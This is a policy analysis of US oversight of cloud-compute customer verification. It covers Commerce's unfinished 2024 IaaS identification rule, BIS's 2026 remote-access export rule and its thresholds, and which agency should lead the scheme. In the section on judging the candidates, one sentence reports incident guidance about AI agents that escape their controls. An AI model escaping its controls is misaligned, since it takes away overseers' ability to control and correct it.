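# Choosing the lead US agency for overseeing cloud compute customer verification

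## What customer verification involves and what a lead agency would do

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the buildings, servers and chips. A customer pays by the hour to use the machines, sending in programs and data from anywhere and getting back the results, while the chips stay in the provider's building. When the customer rents raw processing, storage or networking and runs its own software on it, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A person who types questions into a chatbot is not an IaaS customer, because another company runs the software.

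Many customers rent from a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk from a provider and rents it out in smaller amounts. The provider's records may then show only the reseller's name, and the end user may be two or three contracts away from the company that owns the chips.

Customer verification, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), means establishing who a customer is, who owns or controls it and, in stronger forms, what it will use the service for. American cloud providers check that a customer can pay. They also have reason to check its name against the Treasury's blocked list, because sanctions law forbids dealings with people on that list. No general federal rule requires them to find out more.

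The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has a rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. It has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text of the rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have not left the country. Commerce proposed a rule in 2024 for identifying foreign customers of American cloud providers, but had not put it into force by December 2026.

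On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so a Commerce document may now call an AI chip an "SI chip". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not revise older regulations.

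### One sign-up, from identity check to report

Suppose a company registered in Delaware asks a cloud provider to rent it 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a Virginia data centre for three months. A holding company in Singapore owns the customer, and a technology group in Shenzhen owns the holding company, but the order form lists neither owner. Under a full verification scheme, the provider would handle the order in five steps.

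The check would start with the customer's identity: its legal name, registration number, address, signatory and payment account. The Delaware company passes this step because everything it has stated so far is true. The government could specify which documents count as proof, how long the provider must keep copies and which names it must refuse. It would also have to decide whether resellers must run the same check on their own customers. If they don't have to, anyone who wants to avoid the check can buy through a reseller. For data centres abroad, BIS has closed this gap on paper because its rule counts access through an intermediary (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026).

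A customer's ownership is harder to verify. Delaware does not publish the owners of the companies it registers, so the provider must ask for an ownership chart and judge whether it is accurate. BIS now expects foreign data centres to look for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. According to The National Law Review, BIS says companies could otherwise escape the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A government agency could set the share of ownership that counts. It could also compare the chart with foreign-investment filings and intelligence reports, which no provider can do, and might find, for example, that a group in Shenzhen owns the customer.

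The company then states what it wants the chips for, such as a model that detects payment fraud. This statement only matters if some uses lead to a refusal or further questions, and the government would have to say which. BIS began to do so in a May 2025 policy statement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises. The statement covers supplying cloud providers with advanced chips to train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries, which BIS called a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. The 2026 rule goes further and gives one stated use legal effect. It exempts data centres that serve a restricted company only with a "commercial recommender system", which is software that ranks products or posts. Somebody has to judge whether such a claim is true, and billing records will not be enough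 to do that.

The provider monitors the customer's use over the three months that follow. It can see how many chips are running, for how long, how much traffic passes between them and who pays, all without reading the customer's data. A thousand chips running in sync for weeks suggests a training run. If the order grows to 5,000 chips, or the company starts renting its share to someone else, the answers it gave at sign-up are out of date. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use abroad as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A domestic scheme could take a similar approach, with an agency defining which changes require a provider to repeat its sign-up questions.

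The last step is the report, which could be modelled on the monthly filings that BIS now requires from suppliers who ship advanced chips without a licence to American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to the National Law Review, those filings give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date.

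The main reason to send this information to the government, instead of leaving it in the provider's files, is that customers can split their orders. If the Delaware company rents 333 or 334 chips from each of three unrelated providers, each provider sees a mid-sized customer, and only a body that receives all three reports can see that the company has rented a thousand. That body could then demand a licence application, order the providers to cut the customer off, or ask them to keep serving it while investigators watch.

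### Whom the government would be looking for

How many customers should be verified depends on what the government wants to learn. Arguments for cloud verification often conflate three purposes that concern quite different people.

Whether a customer matters for keeping controlled chips from foreign adversaries depends on who owns it and how much computing power it rents. The relevant customers have a parent company in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country, the export regulations' list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips such companies can access at one data centre or a linked group. The National Law Review estimates that it takes 758 H100s to cross that threshold. The Delaware company's order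 comes to about 15.8 million TPP, which would count if the data centre were in Malaysia but does not because it is in Virginia.

To stop malicious cyber use, providers need to know who their customers are, and the amount of compute a customer rents is almost useless as a filter. An intruder may need only one ordinary server, with no AI chip, for an afternoon, and may pay with a stolen card. Using an American server also makes the intruder's traffic look domestic. To find that customer, providers would have to quickly check identities across a vast number of small accounts, nearly all of them harmless. Information about corporate ownership is little help when the customer is an individual with a false passport.

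Finding out about very large AI training runs is a different problem, because the few customers involved are mostly American and well known, and have no reason to lie about who they are. But the government doesn't know how large a run is or when it starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

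That figure is far from the export threshold. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so 12 million TPP in 16-bit arithmetic is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. With every chip at its theoretical maximum, a run of 10^26 operations would take a little over four years at that speed, and about twelve days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. A reporting threshold set for frontier training would exclude the Delaware company, while one set for export control would cover many ordinary businesses if it applied to American customers too. The intruder with one server would fall below both thresholds.

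Cloud verification also misses some large training runs, because a developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does, is not a cloud customer.

### The work of oversight and who might do it

Whatever the purpose, oversight consists of five jobs: writing the rules, setting the technical thresholds, receiving reports, checking names against intelligence, and inspecting providers and penalizing those that break the rules. These jobs require different staff and resources. Writing rules requires lawyers and a statute. Receiving reports requires a secure database and enough analysts to read them. Intelligence checks need staff with clearances, and inspections need investigators who are willing to be unpopular.

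Setting and reviewing thresholds requires permanent engineering staff. By The National Law Review's figures, it takes 758 H100s to reach BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP, but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. As chips improve, a fixed threshold therefore covers orders of fewer chips, and someone has to decide whether that tightening is welcome or unintended. BIS did not convert its threshold into numbers of chips, so lawyers had to do it.

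One agency need not do all five jobs, and the government already divides them in odd ways. BIS (2026) described its remote access rule, on releasing it, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS must still issue licenses under the rule and enforce it, and companies must ask BIS what its clauses mean, even though BIS says others wrote it.

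A lead agency is meant to prevent this. It has final responsibility for the scheme, even when other bodies carry out parts of it. There are six candidates.

- BIS licenses exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It has its own enforcement agents and already runs the remote access rule.
- The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks verify their customers and file confidential reports of suspicious activity. It keeps those reports in a database that investigators elsewhere in government can search.
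- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure to defend their networks. It works mainly through advice and partnership, though some companies have a legal duty to report cyber incidents to it.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance within Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year and reports that it has no permanent leader.
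- An interagency committee would bring several departments to one table, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does for foreign takeovers and Team Telecom does for foreign stakes in telecommunications. Such a committee usually decides case by case and relies on its members' staff.
- A new regulator would need an act of Congress, which could give it power over American and foreign customers alike. It would begin with no staff, no records and no history of enforcement.

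### How to judge the candidates

Five criteria separate these bodies. Each comes with a test that an outsider could apply from public records or a few well-aimed questions.

| Criterion | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Statutory authority | Find the words in an existing statute that let the agency require a provider in the United States to collect and hand over facts about a customer. Do they still apply when the customer is American? |
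| Technical expertise | Show the agency's own staff a customer's order. Can they work out its computing power, and whether it could train a given model, without the provider's help? |
| Intelligence links | Give one of the agency's officers a customer's name. Can that officer search classified records and send the provider a usable answer within days? |
| Enforcement culture | Count the agency's inspections and penalties over the past five years against companies that did not want to cooperate. |
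| Risk of fragmented jurisdiction | With this agency in the lead, count the bodies to which a provider must report one customer. Who decides when two of them disagree? |

A lead agency needs legal authority first, because it can hire engineers and sign information-sharing agreements but cannot grant itself new powers. Even a long-established agency may lack clear authority over cloud compute. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations. BIS supported a bill to extend its powers, but the bill has not become law.

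To pass the intelligence test, an agency must be able to check customers against classified files and tell the provider to refuse those who match. An agency may meet only one of these requirements. A match doesn't help the provider if secrecy rules stop the agency from telling it to refuse the customer.

A long list of penalties is an advantage against front companies but may be a drawback with American developers, which will tell an adviser things they would keep from an inspector. Guidance on AI incidents that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in October 2026 relies on such candour. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and should volunteer details of AI agents that escape their controls to CAISI and the NSA. It is unclear how much companies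 would continue to volunteer after CAISI issued its first fine.

The same guidance can lead a provider to report a single incident to three federal bodies. Reporting to all three is a nuisance, but conflicting instructions from them are a bigger problem. If export officials tell a provider to cut the Delaware company off today, and investigators ask it to keep the machines running for another month, the provider needs to know which instruction to follow.

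## The Commerce Department's 2024 rule for identifying foreign cloud customers

The Commerce Department wrote the only customer verification rule that the federal government has drafted for American cloud providers. The draft stems from *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify their foreign customers, and to give itself a way to cut off foreigners who abused the service.

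Commerce asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It had still not proposed a rule in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI, which added two duties for cloud providers. Providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person rented their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers verified customers too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the draft rule that Commerce published on 29 January 2024, combined the two orders. The comment period closed on 29 April, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024).

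Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but his own 2021 order remains in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March 2026, renewed for a year the emergency on which the 2021 order rests. It marks Biden's order as revoked, but not the 2021 order. Commerce could therefore still finish the core of the rule, but the order that called for reports on AI training and duties for foreign resellers is gone. Commerce might be able to keep the reseller duties under the 2021 order, which also covers foreigners who sub-lease cloud services, but the training reports have no other obvious legal basis.

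Commerce's published plans give little reason to expect a final rule soon. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers the year to 31 October 2026. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of Commerce's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists dozens of rules as short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn, but doesn't include the cloud rule. The firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so the omission doesn't prove that Commerce has dropped the proposal. The most similar rule in the digest, on risky transactions involving data centres, is on the long-term list, which means Commerce expects no action on it within twelve months.

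### What providers would have had to do

The draft rule covered every American company that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), regardless of the size of the company or the order, and it included free trials. American resellers had the same duties as the companies that own the servers, but they could adopt their supplier's procedures instead of writing their own.

Each provider would have had to write and follow a "customer identification program", an idea that Commerce took from the rules for banks. The programme had to give the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knew who each foreign customer was. At a minimum, the provider would collect:

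- the customer's name, address and the places from which it would use the service
- the source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with the date and time of each login
- for a company, the country or state whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners.

A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. Providers could verify this information with documents or by other means. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce did not ask for national identification numbers because it thought checking them would burden providers too much.

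A Delaware company with a parent in Shenzhen would count as an American customer, but the provider would still have to try to identify the people who own or control it. If no single person owned at least a quarter of the Shenzhen group, the provider would have to determine whether anyone had "substantial control", and Commerce was still asking the public how to define that term.

Each provider would certify to Commerce once a year that its programme met the rule. On the form, it would describe its checks, report the number of its customers and the number and locations of its foreign beneficial owners, list its foreign resellers, and explain every foreign account it had failed to verify. Commerce could require a provider to supply its written programme within ten days, assess providers it thought risky, and request an audit.

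Customers' names would mostly have stayed with the provider. Commerce wanted providers to have the records ready for investigators who came with a legal demand, which the Stored Communications Act (SCA) often requires. This would not have solved the problem of split orders, because Commerce would have received totals from each provider with no way to connect them.

Providers would be responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider would collect each reseller's written programme and certify it every year. If it had evidence that a reseller wasn't running one, or wasn't making a good-faith effort to keep hackers out, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

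The draft rule would have required cloud providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer wanted to train a large AI model. A provider would have had 15 days to report the deal, from when it happened or when the provider learned of it. The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the trained model. Commerce borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from the export regulations. The definition included awareness that a reportable deal was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the requirement by avoiding the facts. But Commerce did not say how large a model had to be. It planned to set the technical conditions in later notices, so providers could not tell from the draft which customers they would have to report.

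A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identification programme. It would have to show that it ran a good "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" by listing the warning signs of hacking, watching accounts for them and responding when they appeared. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Sharing threat data through an industry consortium and volunteering evidence to law enforcement would count in the provider's favour. An exempt provider would still have to report training runs.

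This alternative may well have been better than the main rule for catching hackers, because an intruder with a stolen card can pass an identity check but eventually has to do something suspicious. It would have been much worse for finding out who owns a customer. Commerce believed that four large companies dominated the market, and if all four had won exemptions, the identification programme would have applied mainly to their smaller competitors.

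Finally, Commerce gave itself two "special measures". It could forbid or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking or offering them to hackers. It could do the same for foreign persons in a whole country if a significant number of people there did either. The Secretary would first have to consult six other senior officials and publish an unclassified explanation. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

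These measures would have been too slow to stop someone who needs a server for an afternoon. According to Commerce's introduction to the draft, they would take effect 30 days after publication, but the regulatory text gives providers at least 180 days before they must act. The measures make more sense against a foreign hosting company that has supplied hackers for years.

### Why the scheme rests on emergency powers

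Export control law was a poor fit for this job, since the chips stay in the United States.

Commerce relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, he can regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and require people to keep records of those transactions and report them. These transactions include a foreigner's cloud account, wherever the chips are. The rule relies on the emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

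This let Commerce act without waiting for Congress, but it confined the scheme to foreign persons. An American developer could rent 100,000 chips for a frontier training run and have no obligation to Commerce. The subject of the emergency also limited which large AI models Commerce could ask about, so it had to define them as models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

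Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* explains that Trump's June 2025 order limited sanctions under the same 2015 emergency to foreign persons, and that the administration wanted to prevent the sanctions from being misused against domestic political opponents. The change doesn't amend the 2021 cloud order, but it makes it even less likely that the cloud order will be stretched to cover American customers.

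The rule would still have affected American customers. A provider can't know which customers are foreign until it has asked all of them, and people who want to avoid a check on foreigners will claim to be American. The draft therefore required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who made that claim. Once the provider was satisfied that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the other duties no longer applied to that customer.

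Commerce was unclear about how much information providers should collect from prospective customers. In the rule's introduction, Commerce wanted the full set of basic data from all of them, but the regulatory text requires it only from foreign customers and lets providers decide what they need to identify who is foreign. Commerce also asked whether providers should delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. Providers would therefore have held data on a great many Americans, at least temporarily.

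In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. This probably doesn't endanger a verification rule. The case was about whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them, and a duty to identify customers is not a tax. The cloud rule relies on powers to restrict foreign transactions and demand records, which presidents routinely use for sanctions. A provider that sued could still cite the Court's reluctance to read large new powers into general language. Its strongest challenge would be to the questions put to American customers.

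### The office that would have run it

BIS is best known for export licensing, but the cloud rule belonged to a different part of the bureau, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS). Under the draft, anyone who suspected a violation would write to that office, and Commerce stated that such a report was separate from a report under the export regulations. The ICTS rules entered BIS's part of the federal code only in July 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved them from the Office of the Secretary's part.

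Export licensing and the ICTS office's work have little in common. An export licensing officer receives an application for a particular shipment and decides whether the item may go to that recipient in that country. The ICTS office mostly deals with foreign technology coming into the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes the office's task as writing rules that restrict Chinese access to American cars, telecom networks, drones and data centres, and lists this separately from export enforcement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a process for approving ICTS transactions in advance is still among Commerce's long-term plans.

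The cloud rule would have given the office a third kind of work: judging whether hundreds of companies had sensible procedures and followed them. This is closer to bank supervision than to approving customers one by one, as a licensing officer approves shipments, or banning a class of products. The office did have a useful start, because it already worked under IEEPA and had to assess whether a foreign adversary was behind a supplier.

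A company that broke the rule could have owed $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### The objections

Commenters had raised most of the objections by 2021, and Commerce answered them, without naming the commenters, when it published the draft rule. But commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted providers to keep records across a broad range of services.

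Most of them worried about cost. Commerce replied that each provider could design a programme to suit its own size and risks, and estimated the total annual cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. This range is too wide to be very useful. The top figure counts all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers as possible cloud resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. For the bottom figure, Commerce assumed 25 providers, about half of which already do much of the required work.

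Commerce's low estimate of the rule's cost is hard to believe. The department expected identification and record-keeping to take an employee about 20 minutes per customer. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year would need more than 33,000 hours of work. Even at ten dollars an hour, that would cost more than the low estimate for the whole industry. Software could do much of the checking, but Commerce did not base its estimate on that.

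Commenters disagreed about which services the rule should cover. Some wanted a broad definition, to catch as much hacking as possible, and others wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software or development platforms. Commerce chose a broad definition that included proxy services, the systems that turn web addresses into numerical ones, and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. It excluded companies that only register domain names. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, concluded that many cloud providers could face extensive data collection and reporting requirements.

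Commerce defended the rule's breadth by arguing that foreign hackers can use all these services. That is a fair argument if the aim is to stop hacking, but it doesn't justify the same breadth for a rule about AI chips, since nobody trains large models on proxy services.

Some commenters asked how the rule would fit with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce answered that those laws either did not protect the information or contained exceptions that would allow its collection. This answer was brief for a rule that would have required companies to log the time and internet address of each visit by a foreign customer. Commerce also proposed that providers restrict access to the records, including among their own staff. Other commenters wanted investigators to get more data, especially about the owners of domain names.

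Some commenters predicted that foreign customers would leave for providers based abroad. Commerce replied that the Secretary would have to consider any competitive harm before choosing a special measure. That requirement covers customers lost to bans, but not those who leave because a foreign provider doesn't ask who owns them. Commerce made one real concession to industry by excluding the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The exclusion may have opened a gap, because a subsidiary that rented out its own servers abroad would apparently have had no duty to verify its customers.

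The most damaging objection was that competent hackers would get around identity checks. Commerce had no direct answer. Its best reply was the exemption for providers that monitor customers' behavior, which is an argument for relying less on identity.

### Commerce's record as lead

A 2021 presidential order gave Commerce the authority to verify foreign cloud customers. Commerce took three years to publish a draft rule and had not finished it by December 2026, almost six years after the order. Lack of legal power can't explain the delay, since the order remained in place throughout.

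BIS put the remote access rule into force in 2026, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Commerce seems able to regulate cloud computing when the White House wants it to, but likely to neglect the issue otherwise. The AI half of the 2024 draft was even more vulnerable, because it depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke. A statute would protect a lead agency's authority from being revoked this way, but the work could still be neglected.

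The draft also suggests that Commerce had not planned for the size of the job. Commerce estimated that reviewing providers' notifications would cost the government $409,200. But its stated assumptions were 500 notifications, two officials spending ten hours each per notification, and pay of $102.30 an hour, which multiply to $1,023,000. The lower figure would pay for about two full-time officials and the higher one for about five. Inspections and investigations would have needed more people, but Commerce gave no estimate for them.

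Commerce had also left open several decisions that normally fall to a lead agency. It had not set the threshold for reporting AI training or decided whether it would approve providers' programmes before they took effect. It asked the public whether providers should send their warning signs of hacking to Commerce or to another agency.

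## Export controls on renting AI chips remotely

For most of the past two decades, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud providers that export controls did not apply to renting out computing power. In November 2026, it changed that position for data centres abroad. Because the statute it used was written for items that cross borders, BIS can now ask about the customers of a data centre in Malaysia but not of one in Virginia.

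The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government require a licence when someone exports a controlled item from the United States, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. An item can be a product, a piece of software or technical know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the controlled items and the destinations, users and uses that require a licence. The regulations still apply to American chips after they are sold, so BIS can regulate a foreign data centre even if it has no American owner.

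### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The chips stay with the provider while the customer sends in its data and gets back the results.

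BIS extended this reasoning twice. In 2011 it advised that a provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and so did not need export licences for the foreign employees who maintained its servers. It reaffirmed its position in 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS also did not treat foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

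Restricting chip exports but not remote access to chips made sense when the main worry was a foreign army getting hold of a computer. It makes less sense for AI training, where the valuable thing is the finished model. A company in Shenzhen that trains a model on rented chips can download and keep it, and the model is just as capable as one trained on chips the company owns.

ECRA lets BIS control what Americans do to help foreigners with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if they ship nothing. BIS's May 2025 policy statement called training AI models for Chinese companies a red flag for such uses. According to Mondaq, the statement applied to cloud providers "wherever located", which seems to include those in the United States. But a red flag only means that a provider should look more closely at a customer. It doesn't create a licence requirement for an ordinary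 commercial training run.

### The 2023 control on chips "for" Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions, partly because Chinese companies could buy the chips through their foreign offices. Section 744.23 of the regulations now requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes a parallel change to the rules on foreign-made chips as a way to stop companies from obtaining them through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

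A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips. But BIS did not state whether a Singaporean data centre could buy them and rent them to the same subsidiary, and many companies assumed it could. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

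On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some companies had been unsure which older controls were still in force because BIS had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

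### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had meanwhile been working on a bill to cover rented chips, the Remote Access Security Act, first introduced in 2024 as H.R. 8152. According to a summary republished in EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let BIS require licences and impose penalties when foreign entities access controlled technology over a network, for example through a cloud service. The summary describes BIS as "not authorized" to do this at the time.

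The House passed a newer version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate has its own bill, S. 3519, but neither had become law by December 2026. BIS had argued for the legislation. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse.

The bill would let BIS license remote access, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The location of the chips would matter much less. A Chinese company in Shenzhen that rents chips in Virginia over the internet is a foreign entity using controlled technology through a network, even though nobody has exported a chip.

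The bill would still leave two gaps in a verification scheme. It would give BIS the power to license access, but providers would not have to identify their customers unless BIS wrote a further rule. And because the bill concerns access by foreigners, it would not cover an American developer's training run. It might not cover a Delaware company with a parent in Shenzhen either, depending on whether the final text or BIS's rule counts an American subsidiary of a foreign company as foreign.

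### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS went ahead without the bill. It announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026 and filed the text the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments.

Its main provision, a new section 744.24, requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

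An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is multiplied by eight to give a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The Diffusion Rule had allowed shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, though it counted chips shipped to a customer and not computing power rented out.

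The threshold applies to all the relevant customers together. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from one data centre, they have access to 12.7 million TPP between them, and the data centre's next shipment of chips needs a licence. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one facility, so splitting customers between them doesn't avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating the computers that serve these customers from the rest.

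But two rival providers' data centres aren't linked just because they share a customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three competitors, and its orders alone would not take any of them over the threshold. The rule doesn't require data centres to routinely send BIS their customer lists.

#### Two layers of customer checks

BIS expects chip suppliers to ask how the data centres they sell to verify their own customers. A company that sells servers to a Japanese data centre, for example, must ask how it verifies the customers who rent from it, and keep the answers in case BIS wants them. The data centre must check who owns or controls those customers.

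The ownership question covers more companies than the licence requirement, which depends on whether a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in certain countries. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the rule also requires scrutiny of customers with "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in those countries. On that reading, a Japanese start-up with one small Chinese investor would need scrutiny, even though it may not count towards the threshold. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 rule for American cloud providers would have used a 25 percent ownership test alongside a test for control.

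Checks must also cover the work a customer does for others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the control covers a non-Chinese customer that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singaporean AI lab with no Chinese owners could therefore count towards the threshold because of one Chinese client. A chip supplier probably couldn't find out about that client unless the lab told the data centre.

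The rule gives data centres a strong reason to answer suppliers' questions. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A supplier that ships anyway risks a penalty. The rule effectively makes chip suppliers gatekeepers, and they have leverage because data centres need new chips every few years.

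Suppliers have less leverage once the chips arrive. They must warn recipients that they will need a licence if they later start renting more than 12 million TPP to the restricted customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the recipient must get that licence itself. BIS will then have to learn of the change from the data centre, an informant or its own investigators.

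#### The deadline and the exception

Data centres already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, those that carry on without one "could face future export restrictions".

The exception for commercial recommender systems does not cover systems that generate new content, and the supplier must file a report with BIS to use it. The exception makes commercial sense because recommendations are a large part of what Chinese shopping and video companies do. But chips that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night, and a report filed before the chips arrive won't show that.

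### Chips in American data centres

The rule's largest gap is that its wording leaves out chips in American data centres. According to the National Law Review, the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a "foreign country", and BIS's instructions on customer checks refer to the "foreign data center".

Under this rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to start renting 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, and its chip suppliers must ask about its customers. The rule requires neither if the company rents the same chips in Virginia. American providers get no exemption for their data centres abroad, as WilmerHale points out, but one could apparently comply by moving a Chinese customer from its Malaysian site to its Virginian one.

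Keeping rented chips in the United States has some security advantages. The government can search a data centre in Virginia with a warrant, cut off its customers under sanctions law and prevent anyone from quietly shipping its chips to China. But it needs to know who the customers are to do any of this, and the unfinished 2024 rule would have required providers to find out.

### Did BIS have the authority?

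Critics can easily argue that BIS lacked authority for the rule, because BIS advised for years that computing services were outside the regulations and then supported a bill to change the law. WilmerHale quotes the outgoing Congress's description of that bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. The bill did not become law, and BIS issued the rule anyway.

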